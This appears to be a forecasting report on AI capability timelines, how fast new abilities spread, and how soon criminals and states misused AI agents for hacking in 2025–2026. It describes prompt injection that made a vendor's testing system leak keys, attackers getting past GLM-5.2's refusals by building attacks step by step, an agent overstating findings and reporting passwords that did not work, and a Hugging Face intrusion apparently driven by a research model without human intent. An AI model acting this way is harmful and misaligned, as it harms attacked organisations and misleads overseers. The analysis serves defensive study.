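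The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecasts much slower progress. It considered when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such AI exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about a 20% overall chance by 2039. Lifland and colleagues give a harder milestone a higher chance of arriving more than ten years earlier, so different definitions cannot fully explain the gap.

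*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review by the research organisation RAND, reports a similar spread. Forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power fall in the 2030s. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, down from 2060 in a survey a year earlier. Respondents to the later survey put the full automation of labour at 2116, perhaps because that also requires employers to adopt the machines.

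The best recent evidence for later dates is Naam's finding that agents at OpenAI and Google do worse on real work than on tests. If those agents still need help with tasks that take hours, replacing all the researchers within a year would be a very large jump. Lifland and colleagues rely instead on evidence from Anthropic. Figures from Anthropic comparable to OpenAI's would probably narrow the disagreement more than another survey would.

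Forecasters' past accuracy does not show whose long-run predictions to believe. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-run risks. In the AI 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to prepare for several futures and to decide in advance what evidence would make them reassess, such as AI completing multiweek software projects alone. By November, agents had reached tasks of about one week on METR's tests.

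### Forecasts of harm

Forecasters in the AI 2025 survey answered 11 questions, none of them about whether an agent would harm anyone. The four closest were about whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for hacking, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could grade that question.

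The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The three graded forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters, but they clearly did worse here than when predicting test scores. Many had doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help with such weapons. The forecasts were only about how OpenAI would rate its models, and those ratings can change without anyone being harmed.

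*AI 2027* predicted that, in ordinary use in 2025, AIs would not again do anything as extreme as Google's Gemini telling a user to die, unless users prompted them to. xAI's chatbot Grok later called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project listed this as a possible counterexample but was unsure how much it counted, because users had partly prompted it.

Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that people would permanently lose control of some AI systems during 2026. The forecast has a deadline and a clear definition, but if no such loss occurs, that will hardly show whether 0.5% was a better estimate than 5% or 0.05%. Only a large set of similar forecasts could test probabilities this small.

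In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. It did not specify how large an increase would count. A rise in attacks alone would not prove the forecast right, because attacks can also increase for other reasons.

Its May 2025 assessment was more specific, calling fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks unlikely before 2027. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means roughly a 25% to 35% chance. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, driven mainly by an OpenAI research model, might count against this forecast, depending on how much people contributed, what counts as advanced, and whether an attack has to be intentional. Even if it counts, it is only weak evidence that the forecast was wrong, because events with a 30% chance should happen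 nearly a third of the time.

Therefore, only three of the forecasts discussed here, those from *AI 2027*, Cotra and the National Cyber Security Centre, named both a harmful event and a deadline. They are too few, and the events too different, to show whether people tend to expect harm too early or too late.

### Would extending the trend have worked better?

The table compares three forecasts for the end of 2026 with extrapolations of two trends. One trend uses METR's original doubling time of seven months. The other uses 4.4 months, which ryan_greenblatt estimated for 2025 and published in August 2025, so all these forecasters could have used it. The extrapolations start in November 2025 for the first two rows and on 20 April 2026 for the third.

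| Forecast | People's median | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.4 months | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff, 50% horizon | just over 20 hours | 10 hours | 21 hours | about 40 hours |
| Cotra in January, 50% horizon | 24 hours | 17 hours | 37 hours | about 40 hours |
| Expert panel, 80% horizon | 3.4 hours | 3.4 hours | 5.6 hours | about 8 hours |

Extrapolating the recent trend would have been clearly more accurate than Cotra's forecast or the expert panel's, and about as accurate as the METR staff's. The older trend would have been less accurate than Cotra's and the staff's forecasts, and no more accurate than the panel's. Forecasters were right to predict above the long-run trend, but most still predicted too low. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours is close to the midpoint between the two trends, measured in doublings, which was sensible when nobody knew which trend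 would hold.

Choosing the faster trend is easier in hindsight. A short run of data can mislead, and the post *METR Time Horizons* gave a good reason in early 2026 to expect slower growth soon. People who expected a sharp acceleration had also recently been wrong. ryan_greenblatt had thought 50% horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but METR measured GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes that month. Opus 4.6 was the first model in METR's series to pass eight hours, six months later.

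The same forecaster can overestimate AI progress in one forecast and underestimate it in the next. Cotra, who came third in the AI 2025 survey, overestimated almost every test score in it and then underestimated time horizons in 2026. Superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did in 2022, but slightly faster progress by spring 2026. Correcting for a group's last error would often have made the next forecast worse.

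Outdated starting points caused errors in both the revenue forecast and the expert panel's forecast. If the panel had started from the 3.1 hours that METR reported on 8 May, even doubling every seven months would have given nearly seven hours by December, and doubling every 4.4 months more than ten. The latest evidence, about eight hours, falls between those two figures. For a forecast less than a year ahead, finding out which models existed but had not yet been measured would have helped the panel about as much as choosing the right doubling time.

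## How long does a new capability take to reach wide use?

In 2026, the public got access to a model as capable as Anthropic's best about 15 weeks after the company's staff did. Models that anyone can download took roughly four to eight months to match the leading closed ones. Programmers adopted agents within months, but wide use has barely begun in most other work.

A forecaster who has estimated when an agent will first succeed in a laboratory can use these delays to estimate when many people will have the same ability. The steps overlap, so adding up all the delays would give a date that is too late.

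### From Anthropic's staff to the public

By the time Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, its staff had been using an early version for six weeks, but the company did not put the model on sale. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, relays Anthropic's explanation that the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

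About 50 organisations initially got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to the vendor WaveSpeed. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many of these supply power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic picked organisations where losing control of the software would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

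| Date in 2026 | Event | Weeks since staff began using the model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version | 0 |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get access | 6 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 8 |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces access for about 150 more | 14 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to everyone | 15 |
| 12 June | A US government order leads Anthropic to switch Fable 5 off | 15 |
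| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | 18 |

The restriction delayed wider access to some hacking skills by only 16 days. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Mythos Preview was clearly better at turning known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks, scoring 57.2% against GPT-5.5's 40.7%. CAISI switched off some safeguards for these tests, so ordinary users of GPT-5.5 could not get all of the ability it measured.

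Anthropic wrote on 2 June that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. A week later, it made such a release. Anthropic explained that the new model came in two forms: Fable 5, which blocks risky work in hacking and biology, and Mythos 5, which lifts those blocks for a small number of trusted partners. An outsider who had read the 2 June post would probably have forecast a much later release date.

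Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that to comply, the company had to disable both models for all customers. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that other models, including GPT-5.5, could already do what the demonstration showed. *Fable's Return and Fallout* says access returned on 1 July.

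The length of the restricted step therefore depends on the capability. It lasted nine weeks for programming and office work, from 7 April to 9 June, but has not ended for hacking without the blocks. Anthropic still limits access to organisations it has vetted, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its page for the version released in November.

### When anyone can download an equal

A developer that runs a closed model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users and, as Anthropic did in June, switch the model off. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases a model's weights. Anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately.

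To measure how far open-weight models trail, researchers look for the date when closed models first had the same ability. CAISI borrows a method from the marking of school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates models' abilities by choosing the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. In May, its estimates put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, level with GPT-5 from eight months earlier. DeepSeek was far behind GPT-5.5, whose odds of solving a given task were well over ten times DeepSeek's on CAISI's scale.

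The table adds CAISI's July assessment, AISI's figures, the Lyptus estimate that The Decoder reports, Epoch AI's comparison of general ability, and a hacking estimate from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The GLM models come from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Estimate (2026) | Open-weight model | Ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best models since January | General | 4 months on average |
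| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus, early 2026 | GLM-5 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was only two months behind, but the model did worse on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including some that CAISI keeps private. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. A developer can train for a public test on purpose, or the questions can leak into its training data, so the private figures are probably closer to the truth.

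The Lyptus figure is based on a single open-weight model, according to 4o4-ai. The figure equals the doubling time Lyptus found for recent models, so the open model's time horizon was about half that of closed models at the time.

All these estimates describe past delays, so they may not hold after a jump in capability. AISI's estimate of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months it measured for most of 2025. But GLM-5.2 was catching up with closed models from before Mythos Preview, and AISI warns that the result does not predict how soon open models will match newer ones. When the best closed model improves sharply, the delay grows by a month every month until an open model matches it. Epoch AI's October estimate is consistent with this. If it counts from the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August, the best open-weight model at hacking then matched the closed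 models of about February, before Mythos Preview.

The delay also depends on the success rate required, because a first success can spread quickly while reliable success takes longer. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, completed the full attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten runs. Its developer planned to release the weights by 27 July, less than four months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. But on 41 flaws in Chrome's code, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20.

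### The price falls too

Partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*. Two months later, Fable 5 cost $10 and $50, as *Behold Mythos!* reports, and Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40. Prices therefore fell by more than two-thirds in seven months, even though the newer model is better. These are list prices, though, and a company can cut them because the model became cheaper to run or because a rival charged less.

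Open-weight models can cut the cost much further. AISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model that came out five months earlier and did about as well on short hacking tasks. On the tasks that both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. The saving did not extend to long attacks, since V4 Pro got less far through The Last Ones, a test of such attacks, than a weaker closed model had.

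A user who wants to avoid any outside company has to run the model at home, so the relevant price is that of a home computer. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year or less. Toner's rule of thumb was a couple of years.

### Letting agents work alone

People may have a capable agent without letting it act. The best data on this step come from the study Anthropic published in February 2026, which used two samples because each was incomplete. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions, but nearly all the users were programming. The other sample covered many kinds of work from outside companies that build on Anthropic's models, but it consisted of about a million single actions rather than whole sessions.

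The typical stretch of unattended work in Claude Code barely changed in length, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. The growth was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out, so better models cannot fully explain it. Users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it bigger jobs. The figure then fell slightly, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and the newcomers were more cautious.

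Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic thinks they had stopped checking each step and started watching for trouble. Selection may explain some of the difference, since people who dislike handing over control may quit before they reach 750 sessions.

A person seemed to be involved in 73% of the single actions sampled, and 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. Anthropic cannot see what its customers do with an agent's output, so it may have missed some human review. It also relied on Claude to classify the actions, and it has no data on other companies' agents. Because it sampled actions rather than customers, agents that take many steps count for more.

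These figures date from when Claude Code asked permission for every action by default. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions on its individual and team plans in "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks the dangerous ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that the old prompts had protected people very little. Users approved 97% of them, and a quarter of sessions started with permission checks turned off. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among ordinary requests. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

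Anthropic ran the experiment and benefits when agents run longer. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than in their own code. Users had taken hundreds of sessions to come to trust the agent, but a new default gave beginners much the same freedom a week after it was announced. Trends in users' behaviour could not have predicted that change, which matters for forecasting even if auto mode is as safe as Anthropic believes.

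### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect new AI capabilities to take decades to reach wide use in much of the economy, however fast the models improve. Factories took that long to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because rules and liability hold back adoption there. They also distrust headline adoption figures, because someone who opens a chatbot once a week counts as a user.

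Access to a new capability can spread within days rather than decades. Three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Some people also use these tools heavily. Anthropic's study of Claude Code from October 2025 to April 2026 reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which answers the objection about casual users, at least for people who chose Claude Code. The share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of agent activity had also more than doubled since late 2025.

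Almost all the strong evidence comes from software. Software accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's February sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Programmers can test an agent's work in minutes and undo it if it fails, and many of them can install a new tool without asking anyone. A hospital that wants an agent to change prescriptions has none of these advantages. I don't expect uptake in such work to be as fast as in programming, and there is no sign in the 2026 data that it has been.

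### Why misuse does not wait

A company that wants a new model can buy access on the day of release, so an equally capable open-weight model mainly offers it a lower price. A thief has to get past safeguards, monitoring and account bans until a model without them is free to download. Some thieves get past these controls on closed models, but once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer stop them from using it. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI had it build attacks step by step.

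Thieves can also tolerate frequent failure. An agent that succeeds once in ten tries is useless for running a payroll, but ten independent break-in attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Failed attempts can alert a network's defenders, but a capability still becomes useful for crime at a lower success rate than for business, and therefore earlier.

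Slow diffusion makes this worse, because defenders are among the slow adopters. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, says that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew does. Open weights do help some defenders, such as Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to protect itself during the July intrusion. But Hugging Face is an AI company, and most hospitals could not have done the same.

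Toner's adaptation buffer is the head start defenders have before a new ability becomes widely available. In their 2023 paper *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained why the richest developers usually find new abilities first, including the dangerous ones. Better training methods let other developers match existing abilities, but they also let the richest developers reach new ones.

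If training a model with some ability costs C today, and the cost falls by a factor of f each year, a developer with a budget of B has to wait

ln(C / B) / ln f years

With invented figures of $100 million for C and $1 million for B, the wait is 4.2 years if costs fall threefold a year and 2.6 years if they fall sixfold. An open-weight release shortens the wait because the developer with $1 million no longer has to train anything. The open-weight delays in the table, given in months, are therefore a better guide to the buffer than training costs.

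In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Lawfare agrees with the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that it is already too late to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. Kimi K3's failures on Chrome's code suggest that, in July, it was not yet too late to keep the strongest of these abilities from them. In August, Z.ai also delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

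Whether a buffer of several months is enough depends on how defenders use it. The first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within two months, and Anthropic says the hard part is now checking, reporting and fixing them. It also estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need such tools, about a thousand times as many as had access in June. Even a published fix can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

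## How soon have criminals and states put agents to use?

In the best-documented cases of misuse, the harm lag has ranged from zero to about three and a half years. Researchers showed in April 2024 that an agent could exploit known software flaws. The first detailed account of a criminal attacking with agents came 16 months later, and the first of a spy agency doing so came 19 months later. Within another year, many other attackers were using agents in the same way.

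### Four harm lags

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 against 15 real flaws that were already public. The agent exploited 13 of them when given their official descriptions but only one without, so it could use flaws that people had found but could rarely find them itself. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) summarises a follow-up study from June 2024, in which teams of agents exploited flaws that nobody had published.

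The table pairs these two demonstrations, and two others, with the first well-documented misuse of each ability. As in the payroll example, the harm lag ends in the month the misuse became public, so the table also shows when the misuse happened. All four accounts of misuse come from Anthropic.

| Ability | First public demonstration | Misuse happened | Misuse became public | Harm lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
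| Exploiting known software flaws | April 2024 | September 2025 | November 2025 | 19 months |
| Running a data theft and extortion scheme | August 2025 | July 2025 | August 2025 | None |
| Exploiting flaws nobody has published | June 2024 | Spring 2026 | September 2026 | 27 months |
| Turning someone else's agent with text it reads | February 2023 | Between December 2025 and August 2026 | September 2026 | 43 months |

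The lag for extortion is zero because the thief attacked before the demonstration was announced. On 28 August 2025, New York University announced that language models could carry out a complete ransomware attack by themselves, according to the reading list in Piracy Monitor's *Anthropic AI attacked by autonomous AI platform*. Anthropic had published the extortion case a day earlier. The two cases are only loosely comparable, since a person directed the real attack and the university's system ran alone.

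These lags depend on which events are paired. If the extortion case counts as the first misuse of the ability shown in April 2024, the lag is 16 months rather than 19. The 27-month lag may also be too long. Zafran, a security company, reports that Google found attackers had used AI to build an exploit for a previously unknown flaw and planned to use it on a mass scale. If Google published that finding before September 2026, the lag is shorter.

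Each lag was probably due in part to a lack of convenient tools. The researchers in 2024 had to build their own agent, while the extortionist used Claude Code, which Anthropic had first released about five months before the attacks. A forecaster counting from the first easy-to-use product would have come much closer to the date of the attacks than one counting from the first research paper.

### Extortion and espionage in 2025

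In July 2025, one criminal used Claude Code to steal personal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files instead of encrypting them. The Japan Times (2025) reported ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000. Besides breaking in, the agent helped decide which data to take and studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025).

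The espionage campaign came two months later and relied on the agent much more. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets, started each operation and approved the main escalations, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack and choosing which data to take. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six such decisions per hacking campaign. People also had to check the agent's results, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes reported passwords that did not work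 or presented public information as a discovery.

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service in mid-September. It spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign while banning accounts and warning victims. It published the case in November.

Outside security researchers were sceptical. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he refused to believe attackers could get so much more compliance from these models than everyone else does. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers had invented nothing new. Others complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces defenders use to look for intruders in their systems, so nobody could check its account.

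The last complaint was the most serious, and Anthropic has since partly answered it by listing such traces for several cases in its 2026 report. Beaumont's point is right but matters less for a forecast, since ordinary attacks do more damage when one person can run many at once. The 80% to 90% figure deserves little weight because it depends on how the work is measured. If an agent sends thousands of requests while a person makes five decisions, the agent has done over 99% of the work if every action counts equally, but far less if the decisions were the hard part.

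### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In November 2025, the company had described attacks that agents carried out under human supervision. By the time of the 2026 report, this method had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated.

| Attacker | Scale |
|---|---|
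| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe; over 300,000 national identity records stolen from a North African government body |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Data of about 200 organisations stolen through one software supplier |
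| One French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 entered |

The activist's campaign is the most informative case for timing. In spring 2026, six to eight months after Anthropic caught the state-backed group, the activist, acting alone, targeted more organisations than that group had. The activist also used an exploit, developed by Claude, for an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. Anthropic does not make clear whether the activist or the agent found the flaw. If the activist did, the misuse only partly matches the 2024 demonstration with unpublished flaws.

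The ShinyHunters affiliates went from first access to bulk theft in a few hours at one company. In the theft from the software supplier's customers, agents did nearly all the work. The Chinese-speaking group had agents search for new flaws around the clock, and one of its projects produced more than a dozen candidate flaws in a month.

None of these attackers used Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic's staff had used an early Mythos Preview since February 2026, and the public had used Fable 5 since June, but the company found no hacking with either class of model up to August. So as far as Anthropic could tell, the harm lag for anything that only those models can do was at least six months. Its safeguards may partly explain the lag, in which case the lag could end when an equally capable open-weight model appears.

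### How automated are the attacks?

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI was automating more parts of cyber attacks but that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack. They knew of at least one real case in which people had stepped in only at critical decisions.

Seven months later, Anthropic described several operations. In the least automated, attackers still used Claude as an assistant to help them write malicious software. The Russian group had agents run commands inside victims' networks while a person made each targeting decision. In three other operations, groups of agents attacked several victims at once, scouting, breaking in and stealing data for hours or days with little supervision. Some recurring jobs, such as collecting documents or renewing stolen access, ran on a schedule with no person involved.

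But people still chose most of the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money. February's statement therefore still holds for deliberate attacks taken as a whole, from choosing a victim to making a profit. The July intrusion into Hugging Face is a separate case because no person intended it. Over those months, nearly autonomous attacks became more common and required fewer people.

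More autonomy did not always mean more damage. A person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic describes. Autonomy mainly reduces the effort each attempt takes, so attackers can go after victims who would not have been worth it before. This is a reason to forecast an earlier date for common harm, but it is much less useful for predicting when the worst single attack will come.

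In AISI's tests, the best models could attack a whole simulated company without human help by late 2026, which suggests that people still take part in attacks partly by choice. A criminal with such a model would still have reasons to pick the victims and handle the money personally.

### When the agent is the victim

Criminals can also attack agents. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. If an agent reads an email that contains an order, it may obey as though the order came from its user. The programmer Simon Willison named this problem "prompt injection" in September 2022. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that attackers could place the order in a web page or message that the model reads during ordinary work, which is the form of the attack that threatens agents.

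Documented losses took much longer to appear. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in the system that an AI vendor used for automated testing. The instructions caused the system to reveal its credentials, including the vendor's paid keys to several companies' models. The criminal then used the vendor's account to run further attacks and tried the same approach on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it.

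Anthropic does not call this the first such loss, and smaller ones may well have come earlier. Still, 43 months is a long delay for a weakness that everyone in the field knew about. The most likely reason is that there was little to steal until companies gave agents keys or the ability to move money. Before that, an attacker could only make a chatbot give a bad answer. If so, the delay should be counted from when agents got that access, and the timing of the next losses should depend more on adoption than on research.

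Attackers who are already inside a computer can use the AI tools they find there. In its investigations of 2025 breaches, the Google-owned security firm Mandiant found malware that looked for such tools on infected machines and used them to search for files (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Attackers also exploit ordinary software flaws in AI products. The security company VulnCheck counted 28 such flaws that attackers had exploited in the first half of 2026.

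The largest theft to involve a victim's own AI tool took place at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. Attackers took $6.3 billion. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, sets out the company's account:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Attackers infect the computer of an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets; Binance notices and replaces it |
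| September | A second engineer, who is looking for a job, receives a message from a fake employer and later runs an infected coding test |
| 20 October | The attackers use that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' systems |
| 29 October | They begin draining the wallets |
| 3 November | Binance publishes its report; about $2.85 billion is frozen or intercepted |

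The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor for the Binance theft (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the hijacked tool was new. Segal says every other step was classic and "none of it required a model". Cybore sells a system for spotting suspicious video calls, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the fake interviews, but Binance's timeline supports the argument.

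The theft is not in the table of harm lags because it may not have depended on AI. The attackers already controlled an engineer's computer and had spent months learning who did what. It is unclear from Binance's account whether they would have failed without the tool, or how much the tool did by itself. Counting all $6.3 billion as a loss caused by an agent would make this by far the largest such harm on record, based on one step out of many.

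### Do attackers exploit new flaws faster?

Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, so agents that can turn flaws into attacks should shorten the time between a fix's publication and the flaw's exploitation. That time has shrunk a great deal, but most of the drop came before agents could have caused it.

*The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) compiles figures from Mandiant and its parent, Google, for the time from a fix to the first exploitation. A negative number means the attacks began before the fix.

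| Year | Days from fix to exploitation |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 |
| 2020 | 44 |
| 2021–2022 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 |

The figure fell by 70 days, and 58 days of that drop came by 2023, before anyone had shown that an agent could exploit a real flaw. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still come from basic human and system failures.

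The average can also fall without anyone reacting faster. If half of all exploited flaws are attacked 30 days before a fix and half 16 days after, the average is −7 days. If attackers start using more secret flaws, it will fall further, even if they take as long as before to exploit published ones.

In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But attackers exploited only about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. The share they exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. These figures suggest that the median fell because of a change among older flaws.

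AI was meanwhile helping people find many more flaws. The number of flaws published rose 45% from the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to exploit rose 10%. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%), about the same rate as for flaws in general. Garrity concludes that AI's effect so far is "real but modest".

Evidence from later in 2026 points to a larger effect. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, takes the 71% figure from the security company Rapid7's report on the third quarter. That figure is hard to reconcile with a median of 80 days unless the two companies are counting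 very different sets of flaws, so the two figures cannot be treated as a trend.

*AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose agents were given a rough idea of a flaw and found it before a public fix existed. Developers of free software often discuss a flaw privately while they prepare the fix, and this practice fails if a rumour is enough for an attacker to find the flaw. One experiment does not show how often this works, but together with GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, it gives a plausible reason why the figures for 2026 could end up worse than one would expect from the first half.

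Slow repairs limit how much difference AI can make. *The find-fix asymmetry* reports that organisations take 48 to 76 days to fix serious flaws in their web applications, and that this has hardly changed. If repairs take 60 days, a typical victim was exposed for 28 days when attackers needed 32 days to exploit a flaw, 55 days when they needed five, as in 2023, and 67 days when the figure was minus seven. Even instant exploitation of every published flaw would add only five days to the 2023 exposure. Most organisations would gain more from faster repairs than they would lose from faster attackers.

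### Why the recorded lags are unreliable

Attackers hide their activity, so the first documented misuse is rarely the first to occur. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases, and one family of malicious software stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. These medians exclude intruders who have not been found. Many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days, so by the time they find a spy, they may be unable to tell how the spy got in, let alone whether the spy used an agent.

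Victims' employees may keep quiet about an attack. Segal points out that an employee who ran a fake employer's coding test has to admit to job hunting to report it.

A victim who notices an intrusion may not notice that an agent carried it out. The attacks in Anthropic's 2026 report used familiar techniques, so a victim might see nothing unusual except the speed. Usually only the company that runs the model can see that a model gave the commands, and it sees only its own customers. All the misuse in the table involved Claude, which probably has more to do with Anthropic's willingness to publish than with attackers' preferences. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware leaves no record with any provider.

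Even a provider's own records can be misleading. The French-speaking activist used stolen keys for a month, which made the attacks look like traffic from the keys' owners. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, but it has described only a few cases in detail, chosen because they were notable or new. It also publishes cases in batches, so one from December 2025 would have been published nine months later, and those nine months would count towards its harm lag.

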